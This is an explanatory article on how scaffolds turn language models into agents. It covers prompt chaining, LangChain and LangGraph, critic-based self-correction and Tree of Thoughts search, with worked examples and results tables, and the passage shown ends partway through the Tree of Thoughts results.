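# Scaffolding language models into agents: Tree of Thoughts, LangChain, AutoGPT and their safety implications

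## What a scaffold adds to a language model

A scaffold is the code and prompts around a large language model that determine what text the model receives, when it runs and what happens to its output. On its own, a model such as GPT or Claude only takes in text and produces a continuation. It cannot look up a fact, open a file or resume a job from the day before. A coding assistant that works through a company's software for an hour contains the same kind of model, surrounded by ordinary code that calls it repeatedly, feeds its outputs back in as new inputs and connects it to tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, expresses this as an equation in which an agentic language model equals a language model plus a harness, another word for the scaffold.

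Scaffolding does not change the model itself. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, uses the term for code built around a model and excludes most code that alters the model's internals, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, likewise counts all of an agent's fixed code as scaffold, separate from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

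### A single call

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program that runs the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until it draws an end token or reaches a length limit. In an example from *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021), a model might continue "I went to the" with "coffee shop". *AI Chains* also points out that early mistakes carry forward because each token becomes part of the input for the next, and that this affects long outputs more than short ones.

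How random the draw is depends on a setting called temperature. If the model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the token's probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being picked at a temperature of *T* = 1. That chance rises to 88% at *T* = 0.5 and falls to 62% at *T* = 2. When *T* is near zero, the program picks the top-scoring token almost every time. At ordinary settings, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

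The model keeps nothing from an exchange after it finishes its output. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". A chat seems to have memory because software resends the whole conversation with every new message. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) notes that this includes tool descriptions that have not changed and old results that nobody will refer to again. OpenAI can store a conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input each time. The history does not have to be genuine. Anthropic tells developers in its Claude documentation that the earlier replies they send do not have to come from Claude.

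A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account in one call. Instructions, tool descriptions, conversation history, documents and the reply must fit inside it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, its current models have a window of a million tokens, and a single reply can use up to 128,000 of them. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect it calls "context rot". So even with a very large window, someone has to decide what to leave out. One common method is compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of a conversation with a summary.

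Resending the full history with every call also gets expensive, because the total number of tokens sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth call sends 100,000 tokens, and the fifty calls together send about 2.5 million. Providers charge less for tokens they have recently processed, but those tokens still take up room in the context window.

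### Reasoning and repeated sampling

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do very little on a hard arithmetic problem if it must answer immediately. Chain of thought addresses this by having the model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, with each step serving as input for later tokens. At first, developers prompted models to do this by including a few worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

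Self-consistency adds a small piece of code that sends the same question many times, at a temperature high enough for the reasoning to vary, and returns the most common final answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. If the samples were independent, a majority of five would be right 68% of the time and a majority of twenty-five about 85%. But if the model were right only 40% of the time, a majority of twenty-five would be right only about 15% of the time. The method works better when many wrong answers are possible, because if the errors are spread among them, the correct answer can be the most common with less than half the votes. In practice, the gain is smaller than the formula suggests because samples from one model are not independent and tend to share the same errors.

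Much of this has since moved into the model. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to write long chains of thought that include checks and backtracking, so nobody has to ask them to reason. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that developers cannot turn off reasoning on that model, released in September 2026, and instead set an "effort" level that governs its depth. Developers are losing control of temperature too. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, lists it in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. A developer can still ask such a model the same question ten times and count the answers, but can no longer control how widely they vary.

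The reasoning takes up space in the context window, and Anthropic bills it as output. It is also the one part of the history that a developer cannot rewrite, because Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature to each block of reasoning and its service returns an error if a developer sends back a modified block.

### The scaffold's four jobs

A scaffold builds the prompt, reads the output, stores state and runs tools. One small example is enough to show all four.

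Suppose a user asks on a Friday when a small town's public library closes today. The model has no clock, and the opening hours may have changed since its training ended. The scaffold first builds a prompt from a standing instruction, the date, the user's question and a description of a search tool. The description gives the tool's name, what it does and its one argument, a query. The scaffold then makes the first call to the model.

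The model responds with a tool call, a piece of structured text that contains the name of the tool and a query, such as the town's name followed by "library opening hours". The model only writes text, so the scaffold runs the search when it detects a tool call rather than an answer. The scaffold then adds both the tool call and the search result to the history.

The scaffold then calls the model a second time, sending everything from the first call followed by the model's tool call and the search result. The result gives the Friday closing time as five o'clock, and the model writes this in an ordinary sentence. Because the output contains no further tool call, the scaffold shows the sentence to the user and stops.

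OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same procedure in five steps, using the weather in Paris as its example instead of library hours. OpenAI has also trained its models on the format it uses to show them tool descriptions, so the model and the scaffold are to some extent designed to work together.

In working software, each of these jobs is more involved. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) builds a small scaffold from scratch that waits for the model's complete response before acting, then checks each tool call's identifier, tool name and argument format. In one case, the model requests two tools at once and the first request fails the check. The scaffold rejects that request, runs the other, and returns the rejection and the result to the model in the original order so that it can try to correct the mistake on the next call. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds decisions about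 when the system validates its work, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. The scaffold can also enforce permissions, because a model's output affects a file or a bank account only if code acts on it, and that code can block the action.

### Chains and agents

The library question could also go through a more rigid program. The first model call would turn the user's message into a search query, the code would run that search, and a second call would write an answer from the results. This is a chain, a fixed sequence of model calls in which one call's output becomes part of a later call's input. Because the programmer set the order in advance, the program makes two calls and one search whatever the user types, even if the message is only "thank you".

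In the earlier version, the model decided whether to search and what to search for, and it could have requested a second search if the first had returned the wrong town. That makes it a simple agent, meaning a scaffolded model that chooses its own next action in a loop until it or the code stops. In each round, the code calls the model, carries out the action it requests, and adds the result to the history before calling the model again. Programmers usually limit the number of rounds, because nothing else guarantees that the loop will end.

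Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang made this distinction in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers. They call systems with predefined code paths "workflows" and systems in which the model directs its own process "agents". A chain is the simplest workflow. In one of their examples, one call writes an outline, the program checks that it meets certain criteria, and if it does, another call writes the document. Other workflows leave a little more to the model. In "routing", a call classifies the request, and its output determines which of several branches written by the programmer the code follows. In "voting", the code runs the same task several times and combines the results, as in self-consistency.

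Choosing an agent over a chain mostly means giving up predictability to handle a wider range of tasks. A programmer can test a chain step by step and knows beforehand how many calls it will make, but a chain works only when the steps are known in advance. It is poorly suited to fixing a fault in a large program, where the files that need changing depend on what the first few files contain. Agents can handle such tasks, but they cost more and one error is more likely to lead to another. Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to start with the simplest design that might work, and add that a single well-prepared call is enough for many applications.

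Not everyone uses their vocabulary. In a blog note on the guide, also titled *Building effective agents*, Willison complained that most people who use the word "agent" seem to assume that everyone else shares their definition. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* counts even a single call with no tools as a degenerate agent, whereas van Duijn and colleagues require that an agent observe the effects of its actions and adapt to them. When a company announces an "agent", it is worth asking whether the programmer or the model fixes the order of the steps.

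### From prompt chains to coding agents

Wu and colleagues introduced chaining in October 2021, with an interface in which people could inspect and edit the steps of a chain. *PromptChainer*, in March 2022, presented a visual tool for building chains; AISafety.info cites it as an early use of the word "scaffolding" for language models. LangChain, a software library with ready-made parts for such programs, appeared in October 2022. AutoGPT, released in March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop that produced its own next steps towards a user's goal. Tree of Thoughts, in May 2023, had a model propose several partial solutions to a problem and judge which of them to pursue. The prominent systems of 2025 and 2026 are coding agents, which read and edit files and run programs, and computer-use agents, which operate a computer through mouse clicks and keystrokes. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent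 Harness* (2026) names Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor as the popular scaffolds for software work. These systems still run the loop from the library example, but developers now train the models to make tool calls and to reason at length before making them.

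## Chaining prompts, and what LangChain provides

Wu and colleagues tried chaining on writing tasks that the models of 2021 handled badly in a single call. One task was to turn blunt notes about a colleague's presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each of three problems: crowded slides, no clear structure and little contact with the audience. A single prompt for the whole task produced an impersonal paragraph that didn't give concrete advice on every problem. Their three-step chain did better. One call extracted the problems as a list, separate calls suggested remedies for each, and a last call wrote the paragraph.

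### The first studies

To test this, the researchers recruited 20 people who worked at a large software company but were not machine-learning specialists. Each participant did one task twice, once with a chain and once in a "sandbox", a plain text box for writing any prompt. The task was either the presentation review or making English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Both interfaces ran the same model, Google's LaMDA, and the researchers varied which one came first.

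Two raters who did not know which interface had produced which text preferred the chained version 85% and 80% of the time. Participants rated the chain 6.2 out of 7 for control and the sandbox 4.5. They spent an average of 14.6 minutes with the chain and 12.4 with the sandbox, a difference that could easily be chance in a group of this size. In the chain, 77% of their text edits refined what the model had written, compared with 41% in the sandbox, where they more often deleted the output and tried again.

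Participants corrected intermediate results before passing them on, so the raters were judging the combined work of a person and a chain. The study doesn't show how much chaining improves the results when nobody checks the intermediate steps. The researchers had also built the chains themselves, for tasks that exposed known weaknesses of single prompts.

In *PromptChainer*, Wu and a larger group studied whether people could build their own chains. Three designers and a developer at Google each prepared a task and then spent an hour building. All four succeeded, and their chains, which included a music chatbot and a story writer, averaged 5.5 steps. One participant, who wanted ideas for summer activities, built a general idea generator followed by a summer filter, so that another season could be substituted later. The study's most useful results are its accounts of how chains broke. It did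 not compare chains with single prompts, and four people are too few to show how often chaining helps.

### A document question, step by step

Suppose a housing association sets up a chat window where tenants can ask questions about its 300-page handbook. A tenant writes, "We're on the third floor with no garden. Can we still get a dog?" The relevant rule is on page 212, under "Animals".

Some of the work happens before anyone asks a question. A *text splitter* cuts the handbook into passages of a few hundred words. An *embedding model* converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A *vector store* saves them. LangChain has a component for each of these jobs, and for each step that follows the tenant's question:

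1. A *prompt template* is a text with blanks. This one asks for a search query that would find the relevant rule, and the program fills the blank with the tenant's message.
2. A *chat model* component sends the completed prompt to a provider such as OpenAI and receives the output, perhaps "dogs in upper-floor flats, permission".
3. An *output parser* turns that output into data that the next step can use. The simplest parser returns a plain string, while others produce a list or a record with named fields and report an error if the text does not fit.
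4. A *retriever* converts the query into a vector and returns the passages with the most similar vectors, say the best four.
5. Another prompt template combines those passages with the tenant's original question and an instruction to answer only from the passages. The second model call then writes, "Yes, but you need the association's written consent."

A common measure of similarity for the retrieval step is the cosine of the angle between the query vector *q* and the passage vector *d*:

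cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖).

It is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The whole procedure is known as retrieval-augmented generation.

LangChain lets a developer join the parts of a chain with vertical bars. For example, `prompt_template | model | parser`, from a code example in Octomind's *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents*, is a complete chain. Much of the library's appeal came from how many things a developer could plug into a chain. *25 LangChain alternatives you must consider in 2025*, by the software vendor Akka, counted over 600 integrations, from vector databases to customer-management systems.

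### Why the same model behaves differently

Both calls in the handbook chain use the same model with the same weights, but they give it different text. Let *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes *y* in response to the prompt *x*. In a two-call chain, a template *A* produces the first prompt, the model writes an intermediate text *z*, and a template *B* produces the second prompt from *x* and *z*. The probability of the final answer *y* is then

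*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z* | *A*(*x*)) × *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *B*(*x*, *z*)).

The weights θ are the same throughout, yet the result generally differs from *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), the distribution for a single call.

One reason to chain prompts is that each call has a narrower task. Wu and colleagues reviewed 73 existing demonstrations of language models and identified eight operations that one call could usually manage, such as classifying an input or extracting facts from it. They set the temperature separately for each operation, at 0.7 for brainstorming and zero for classification. One participant used the sandbox to try to translate sentences and invent new ones in a single prompt. The model couldn't follow the instruction, so the participant wrote the English sentences by hand.

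The calls also receive different context. In the presentation chain, the call that suggests remedies for crowded slides isn't given the other two complaints, so they cannot influence its suggestions.

Finally, nothing in the chain marks earlier output as uncertain. The template inserts that output, *z*, into the next prompt as ordinary text, often under a label such as "Problem:" or "Context:". The prompt doesn't show how probable *z* was or what else the model might have written, so a guess looks the same as a fact.

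### Routing, map-reduce and critics

A participant in the *PromptChainer* study used routing in a product description generator, which sorted attributes into "high end", "discount" and "generic" and sent each kind to its own prompt. Each prompt can then be short and specific. But if the classifier is wrong, the input goes to a prompt meant for another category, and it stays there unless the programmer has added a fallback, such as a "none of these" branch.

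Map-reduce takes its name from a method of processing large data sets on many computers. The code splits a document, runs the same prompt on every part (the "map" step) and uses another call to combine the results (the "reduce" step). It suits questions that retrieval handles badly. If a tenant asks for every charge in the handbook, the four most similar passages will miss most of them. At 500 tokens a page, the handbook comes to 150,000 tokens. The code could cut it into fifteen parts of 10,000 tokens, search all the parts for charges at the same time, and merge the fifteen lists in a last call. Early models had no other way to handle a document of that length. A current model with a million-token window could read the whole handbook in one call, so developers now split documents for speed, or because accuracy drops in long inputs.

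A critic chain uses one call to draft an answer, another to review the draft and a third to revise it. Unlike the tenant's chain, it looks nothing up, so any improvement depends on the model's ability to spot its mistakes.

### How chains break

The simplest failure is output that the next step cannot read. For example, the program expects a short phrase, but the model writes a full sentence containing it. The *PromptChainer* team worked with five engineers and designers for three months before designing its interface, and found that a small edit to one prompt could make a step return numbered lists instead of short phrases, which broke the rest of the chain. Many providers now offer structured output, which holds the model to a format that the developer specifies but does not ensure that the answer is true. LangChain has supported structured output inside its agent loop since version 1.0,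 according to *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones* (Runkle, 2025).

Splitting a task can also remove context that a later call needs. One *PromptChainer* participant had a chain write a story from an outline, with a separate call for each paragraph. The story began with a character called Morris who hates eating flies, and its last sentence implied that he liked them. The same problem arises with the handbook if page 40 defines "household" and page 200 sets a charge "per household", because the call that processes page 200 doesn't include the definition. A programmer can include earlier results with each part, but then the calls have to run one after another.

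The storyteller had another problem, caused by two steps that each worked as instructed. To get a proper ending, the participant added "The End" as the last point of the outline. The next step expanded every point into a paragraph, so it wrote "The End The End The End". A line of ordinary code eventually fixed this by adding the words after the model had finished.

False intermediate claims are harder to catch because nothing visibly goes wrong. Suppose the housing association adds a step that summarises the retrieved passages, and the summary reads "dogs are allowed in upper-floor flats", without the condition about written consent. The final call sees only the summary, so it gives the tenant a fluent answer, and the tenant could lose the dog by relying on it. Every extra step adds another chance of this kind of mistake. But people can read a chain's intermediate text. Participants in the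 flashcard task deleted irrelevant topics before the next step could use them, and *PromptChainer* lets a builder pause a chain, correct one step's output and run the rest. When nobody is there to make such corrections, a critic is the obvious substitute.

### Whether a critic helps

Several papers in 2023 reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of those gains to the use of an answer key. The code in the earlier experiments checked each answer against the key and ended the revisions as soon as the model was right, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Under those conditions, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

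Huang and colleagues then removed the answer key and let the model decide whether to change its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any review and after two rounds of review.

| Model | Maths, first answer | Maths, after review | Common sense, first answer | Common sense, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
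| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Every score fell, but some of the drops were too small to mean much. The researchers tested every model except GPT-3.5 on a sample of 200 questions per test, so GPT-4-Turbo's drop in maths amounts to three questions. With a differently worded review prompt, it lost only one. For that model, the result is closer to no gain than to real harm. Llama-2 got far worse, and so did GPT-3.5 on common-sense questions. The wrong options on those questions are often plausible, so asking the model to look for problems may push it towards one of them.

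Some arithmetic shows why a critic has such a hard job when the first drafts are good. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and the review fixes a fraction *a* of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction *b* of its right ones. The new accuracy is *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*, which is an improvement only if

*a*/*b* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

GPT-4 starts at 95.5% accuracy, so to raise accuracy the review would have to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. For a model that starts at 60%, the ratio is only 1.5.

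The model calls used for criticism could instead generate more answers. Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among separate answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on the maths problems and self-consistency scored 88.2%. They also reran a writing test in which self-correction had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 over seven calls. The review prompt in that test described the task more fully than the original prompt. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and adding self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

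Their objection does not apply to reviews that bring in outside information. A coding agent that runs its program and reads the error message gets information that was not in its draft. In the handbook chain, a critic that compares the answer with page 212 is more likely to find the missing condition than one that only rereads the answer.

Researchers still disagree about unaided self-correction. A June 2024 paper is titled *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, while the subtitle of *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) refers to a "self-correction blind spot". The models in Huang's experiments predate reasoning models, so we can't tell from the 2023 scores how well a 2026 model reviews its own work. A developer with a set of questions and known answers can measure this directly by counting how many answers the review fixes and how many it makes wrong.

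### LangChain from chains to graphs

Harrison Chase released LangChain in autumn 2022 as a side project of roughly 800 lines of code. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls that he had noticed developers building the same few patterns and put them in one package. ChatGPT came out a month later, and the library quickly gained connections to more models and databases, as well as templates that set up common applications, such as question answering over documents, in five lines.

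The library made such short programs possible by hiding the details, and developers began to object once they needed to change them. Octomind, a company that uses agents to write and repair software tests, ran LangChain in production for more than a year before removing it in 2024. Fabian Both, an engineer there, showed that translating one word into Italian took one class and one function call with OpenAI's own library, compared with three classes and four function calls with LangChain. A more serious problem was that his team wanted to change which tools an agent could use partway through a job, but LangChain offered no way to observe the agent's state from outside, so they scaled back their plans. He advised developers to do without a framework, since most applications need little more than a connection to a model, some tools, a vector database and a way to trace what happened. He also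 acknowledged that he would not have designed a better library at the time.

That was one company's experience, but others had similar doubts. In a post published by Microsoft (2024), an engineer who had promoted LangChain in early 2023 withdrew his "unqualified endorsement" of it.

Chase concedes much of this. He dates the wave of complaints to the summer of 2023 and lists hidden prompts, outdated documentation and updates that broke existing programs. The project could fix those, but giving developers more control was harder because the high-level commands that made LangChain easy to start with were also what got in their way. In response, the project launched a separate library, LangGraph, in early 2024 and promised that it would have no hidden prompts.

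In LangGraph, a developer lays out a program as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call or a search, and the edges determine which step runs next. A chain is a graph with a single path. If an edge leads back to an earlier node, the program can loop. In the handbook example, an edge could lead from the retriever back to the query-writing step when no passage fits, with a limit of three attempts. LangGraph also saves the program's state as it runs, so a job can resume after a server crash or wait several days for someone's approval.

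LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, runs on LangGraph. Its main function, `create_agent`, runs the same loop as the library-hours example. Developers can change the loop with "middleware", code that runs at set points in each round. Ready-made middleware can hold a tool call until a person approves it, summarise a long history or remove personal data before the model sees it. Runkle acknowledges in the announcement that the old abstractions were "sometimes too heavy". The project moved older functions into a separate package, `langchain-classic`, so existing programs could keep using them.

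The 2026 releases have mostly extended this agent loop. Version 1.4.0, dated September 1 in LangChain's *Changelog* (2026), added built-in support for MCP, a shared standard for connecting models to tools. Version 1.5 brings back routing, now as middleware that selects a model for each run. It also adds middleware that blocks tool calls it classifies as risky. Deep Agents, another of the project's packages, now starts with an empty base prompt and shorter tool descriptions. According to LangChain, these changes cut the input for a default turn from 5,395 tokens to 1,895 with no loss of quality in its own tests.

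Runkle promised no breaking changes before version 2.0, yet the release notes for `langchain-core` 1.7.0, the package LangChain is built on, have a section headed "Breaking changes". The update changed how tool calls stream to the user's screen, which can cause some older interfaces to stop updating. LangChain tells developers who cannot upgrade every interface at once to stay on an earlier version.

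## How Tree of Thoughts works

Tree of Thoughts is a scaffold that keeps several versions of each intermediate result, whereas a chain passes only one to the next call. At each step, the model writes several possible next steps and judges how promising each one is, and the scaffold continues only from the best. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on three tasks that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, usually failed.

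In the 1950s, Newell, Shaw and Simon began to study problem solving as a search through a tree, where each node is a partial solution and each branch is a move that changes it. Such a search needs a way to tell good partial solutions from bad ones. Programmers wrote the rules for this by hand in the chess computer Deep Blue, while the Go program AlphaGo learned to judge positions through training. Yao and colleagues instead prompted GPT-4 to judge the partial solutions. This takes no extra training, and it also works for tasks such as planning a story, where nobody could write down an exact rule.

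The tree exists only in the scaffold. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes how ordinary code stores the partial solutions and picks which ones to extend, while the model only suggests and judges them.

### Four design choices

A thought is a unit of text that forms one intermediate step towards a solution. A state *s* = [*x*, *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*i*</sub>] consists of the problem *x* and the thoughts so far, *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>*i*</sub>. To use the method, a programmer must choose the size of a thought, a way to generate candidates, a way to evaluate them and a search algorithm.

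A thought must be small enough for the model to produce several good and varied candidates, but large enough for it to judge whether each one helps. A whole book is too big and a single token is too small. As a thought, Yao and colleagues used one equation for an arithmetic puzzle, one word for a crossword and a short plan for a piece of writing.

The thought generator, *G*, produces *k* candidates for the next thought. One option is to send the same prompt *k* times and collect independent samples:

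*z*<sup>(*j*)</sup> ~ *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z* | *s*), for *j* = 1, …, *k*.

The other is to ask for a list of proposals in a single call:

[*z*<sup>(1)</sup>, …, *z*<sup>(*k*)</sup>] ~ *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*z*<sup>(1)</sup>, …, *z*<sup>(*k*)</sup> | *s*).

Independent samples suit long thoughts, because two paragraphs written separately are almost never the same. Independent samples of short thoughts, however, would often repeat the most obvious equation or word. If the model writes the thoughts as a list instead, it can avoid repeating earlier items because they are already in its context. Sharon warns that lists often vary less in meaning than independent samples, because models trained to be helpful assistants tend to favour a few highly probable lines of reasoning.

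The state evaluator, *V*, is the model call that judges how promising a partial solution, or state, is. It can rate each state separately, with a score from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The model bases this rating on a few quick continuations or on common sense. If the aim is to make 24, for example, the numbers 5, 5 and 14 are enough because they add up to it, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small. Alternatively, the prompt can list all the candidates and have the model vote for the best. Voting is easier when quality is hard to score in isolation, as with the coherence of a story. With either method, the scaffold can repeat the request and combine the results, which takes more computation but reduces the effect of one bad judgement.

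The last choice is the search algorithm. This is how the researchers set up their three tasks:

| Task | One thought | Candidates | Evaluation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | An equation | A list of proposals | A label for each state, sampled three times | Breadth-first, keeping 5 |
| Creative writing | A plan for the passage | 5 independent samples | 5 votes | Breadth-first, keeping 1 |
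| Mini crosswords | A word for one clue | Lists of proposals, requested 5 times | A check of every clue still open | Depth-first |

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

The breadth-first version advances all its partial solutions together, one step at a time. *T* is the number of steps, and *b*, the breadth, is the number of states it keeps after each step.

```
ToT-BFS(x, pθ, G, k, V, T, b)
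  S[0] ← {x}
  for t = 1, …, T:
      S′[t] ← all states [s, z] with s in S[t−1] and z in G(pθ, s, k)
      V[t] ← V(pθ, S′[t])
      S[t] ← the b states in S′[t] with the highest V[t]
  return G(pθ, best state in S[T], 1)
```

The loop extends every remaining state in *k* ways, scores the results and keeps the best *b*. After the final step, one more model call turns the highest-scoring state into an answer.

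Sharon points out that the standard term for this is beam search. A true breadth-first search would keep every state at each level. Beam search limits the work, but it can never return to a state it has discarded. If the evaluator ranks the only good state sixth and *b* is 5, the search discards that state and cannot reach the solution.

The depth-first version follows one line of reasoning as far as it will go before trying another. It abandons any state that scores below a set threshold, *v*<sub>th</sub>.

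```
ToT-DFS(s, t, pθ, G, k, V, T, v_th)
  if t > T:
      record the output G(pθ, s, 1) and return
  for each s′ in G(pθ, s, k), most promising first:
      if V(pθ, {s′})(s′) > v_th:
          ToT-DFS(s′, t + 1, pθ, G, k, V, T, v_th)
```

The second "if" prunes the search by skipping any state that scores too low, along with every state that would have followed from it. When the "for" loop runs out of candidates, the program backtracks to the previous state and tries the next option there.

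### A Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. Yao and colleagues illustrate Tree of Thoughts with 4, 9, 10 and 13, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses the same puzzle to teach the method.

Each thought is an equation that replaces two numbers with one, so three equations finish the game. For each step, the table shows a successful branch next to an alternative that the search should drop.

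| Step | Successful branch | Alternative to drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10) | 4 + 9 = 13 (left: 10, 13, 13) |
| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 4, 6) | 4 × 4 = 16 (left: 10, 16) |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

After the first step, the scaffold prompts the model to evaluate each candidate separately. For 4, 4 and 10, the model might find (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 and answer "sure". For 10, 13 and 13, it might try 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 and (13 − 10) × 13 = 39, then answer "impossible". That answer would be correct, since no combination of those three numbers makes 24.

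The scaffold takes three such judgements for each candidate and converts them to numbers. In Sharon's example mapping, "sure" is 2, "maybe" is 1 and "impossible" is 0, so two "sure" judgements and one "maybe" add up to 5. The five candidates with the highest totals go through to the next step.

The search can waste some of those five places on duplicates. For example, 10 − 4 = 6 followed by 13 − 9 = 4 leaves the same two numbers as the successful branch, but the algorithm treats the two sequences as different states. Sharon suggests borrowing duplicate detection from older search programs.

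The amount of work depends on *m*, the number of equations the model proposes for each state. At the first step, there is one state, so the scaffold makes one proposal call and gets *m* candidates. The second and third steps each start from five states, so each takes five calls and produces 5*m* candidates. That makes 11 proposal calls and 11*m* candidates, or 33*m* value samples at three per candidate. If *m* is 8, the search draws 264 value samples to solve one puzzle. The true number would be a little lower, because two remaining numbers can give at most six different results. More generally, with *n* value samples per candidate, the total is

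*nm*(1 + (*T* − 1)*b*),

so the work grows in proportion to the breadth. Without pruning, eight proposals per state would produce 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 candidates instead of 88.

### Results on 100 games

The researchers took their puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them. They used the games ranked 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard, and ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7 between 5 and 16 May 2023.

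| Method | Games solved | Checks answers against the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 7.3% | No |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% | No |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% | No |
| Tree search, breadth 1 | 45% | No |
| Tree search, breadth 5 | 74% | No |
| Direct prompting, up to 10 revisions | 27% | Yes |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | Yes |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | Yes |

Even at breadth 1, where the search keeps only one state, the success rate is 45%. Most of the improvement over chain of thought therefore comes from listing several moves and evaluating them before committing to one. Keeping five states adds another 29 percentage points.

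The project's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reports that a later run solved 69% rather than 74%. The researchers attribute the difference to randomness in GPT-4's output. Both scores are far above those of the other methods.

"Best of 100" is an oracle comparison, meaning that it counts a game as solved if any of the 100 attempts is right. Something outside the model has to pick out the right attempt, and on many tasks a user would have no way to do that. In the Game of 24, however, a few lines of code can check an equation, so a developer could build this method. The tree search in the experiment did not use such a check while running, but Yao and colleagues suggest that it could stop early once it finds a solution.

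The best-of-100 scores also show that GPT-4's failures were concentrated in certain games. If each chain had an independent 4% chance of solving any game, 100 chains would solve 1 − 0.96<sup>100</sup>, or about 98%, of the games. The actual figure was 49%, so all 100 chains failed on about half the games. Sampling more chains helps little on games where the model rarely starts in the right direction.

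The researchers found that problem when they looked at where chains went wrong. About 60% had already failed after the first equation, either because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24 or because the equation was invalid. In the example puzzle, a model can open with "4 + 9" because it chooses those numbers before it has written anything about what they would leave. An ordinary chain then continues from 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. About 40% of chains got past the first equation, but only 4% solved the game, so roughly nine in ten of those that got past it failed at a later step.

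Yao and colleagues tested whether proposing moves or judging them mattered more by substituting a weaker model, GPT-3.5, for GPT-4 in each role. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, tree search solved 19% of the games. GPT-4's proposals with GPT-3.5's evaluations solved 64%, but GPT-3.5's proposals with GPT-4's evaluations solved only 31%. Good proposals mattered more on this puzzle, since an evaluator can only choose among the moves it receives. The result also suggests that using a cheaper model for evaluations could save money.

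### Choosing between plans for a story

In the creative-writing task, the model received four random sentences and had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, ending each paragraph with one of the sentences. The example in Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a programming tutorial, includes one sentence about doing a handstand and another about space smelling of seared steak.

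The tutorial also explains how the code separates the plan from the passage. The prompt asks for both, under the headings "Plan:" and "Passage:". The scaffold first requests five samples and has the provider stop each one at the second heading, so each contains only a plan. The model votes on the plans in five more calls, and the scaffold adds the winner to the end of the original prompt. The model then writes five passages from that plan and votes five more times to select the final one.

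GPT-4 rated the results for coherence on a scale from 1 to 10. Tree search averaged 7.56, chain of thought 6.93 and direct prompting 6.19. Some of the researchers also compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each passage. They preferred tree search in 41 pairs and chain of thought in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, but the evidence would be stronger if the judges had been independent.

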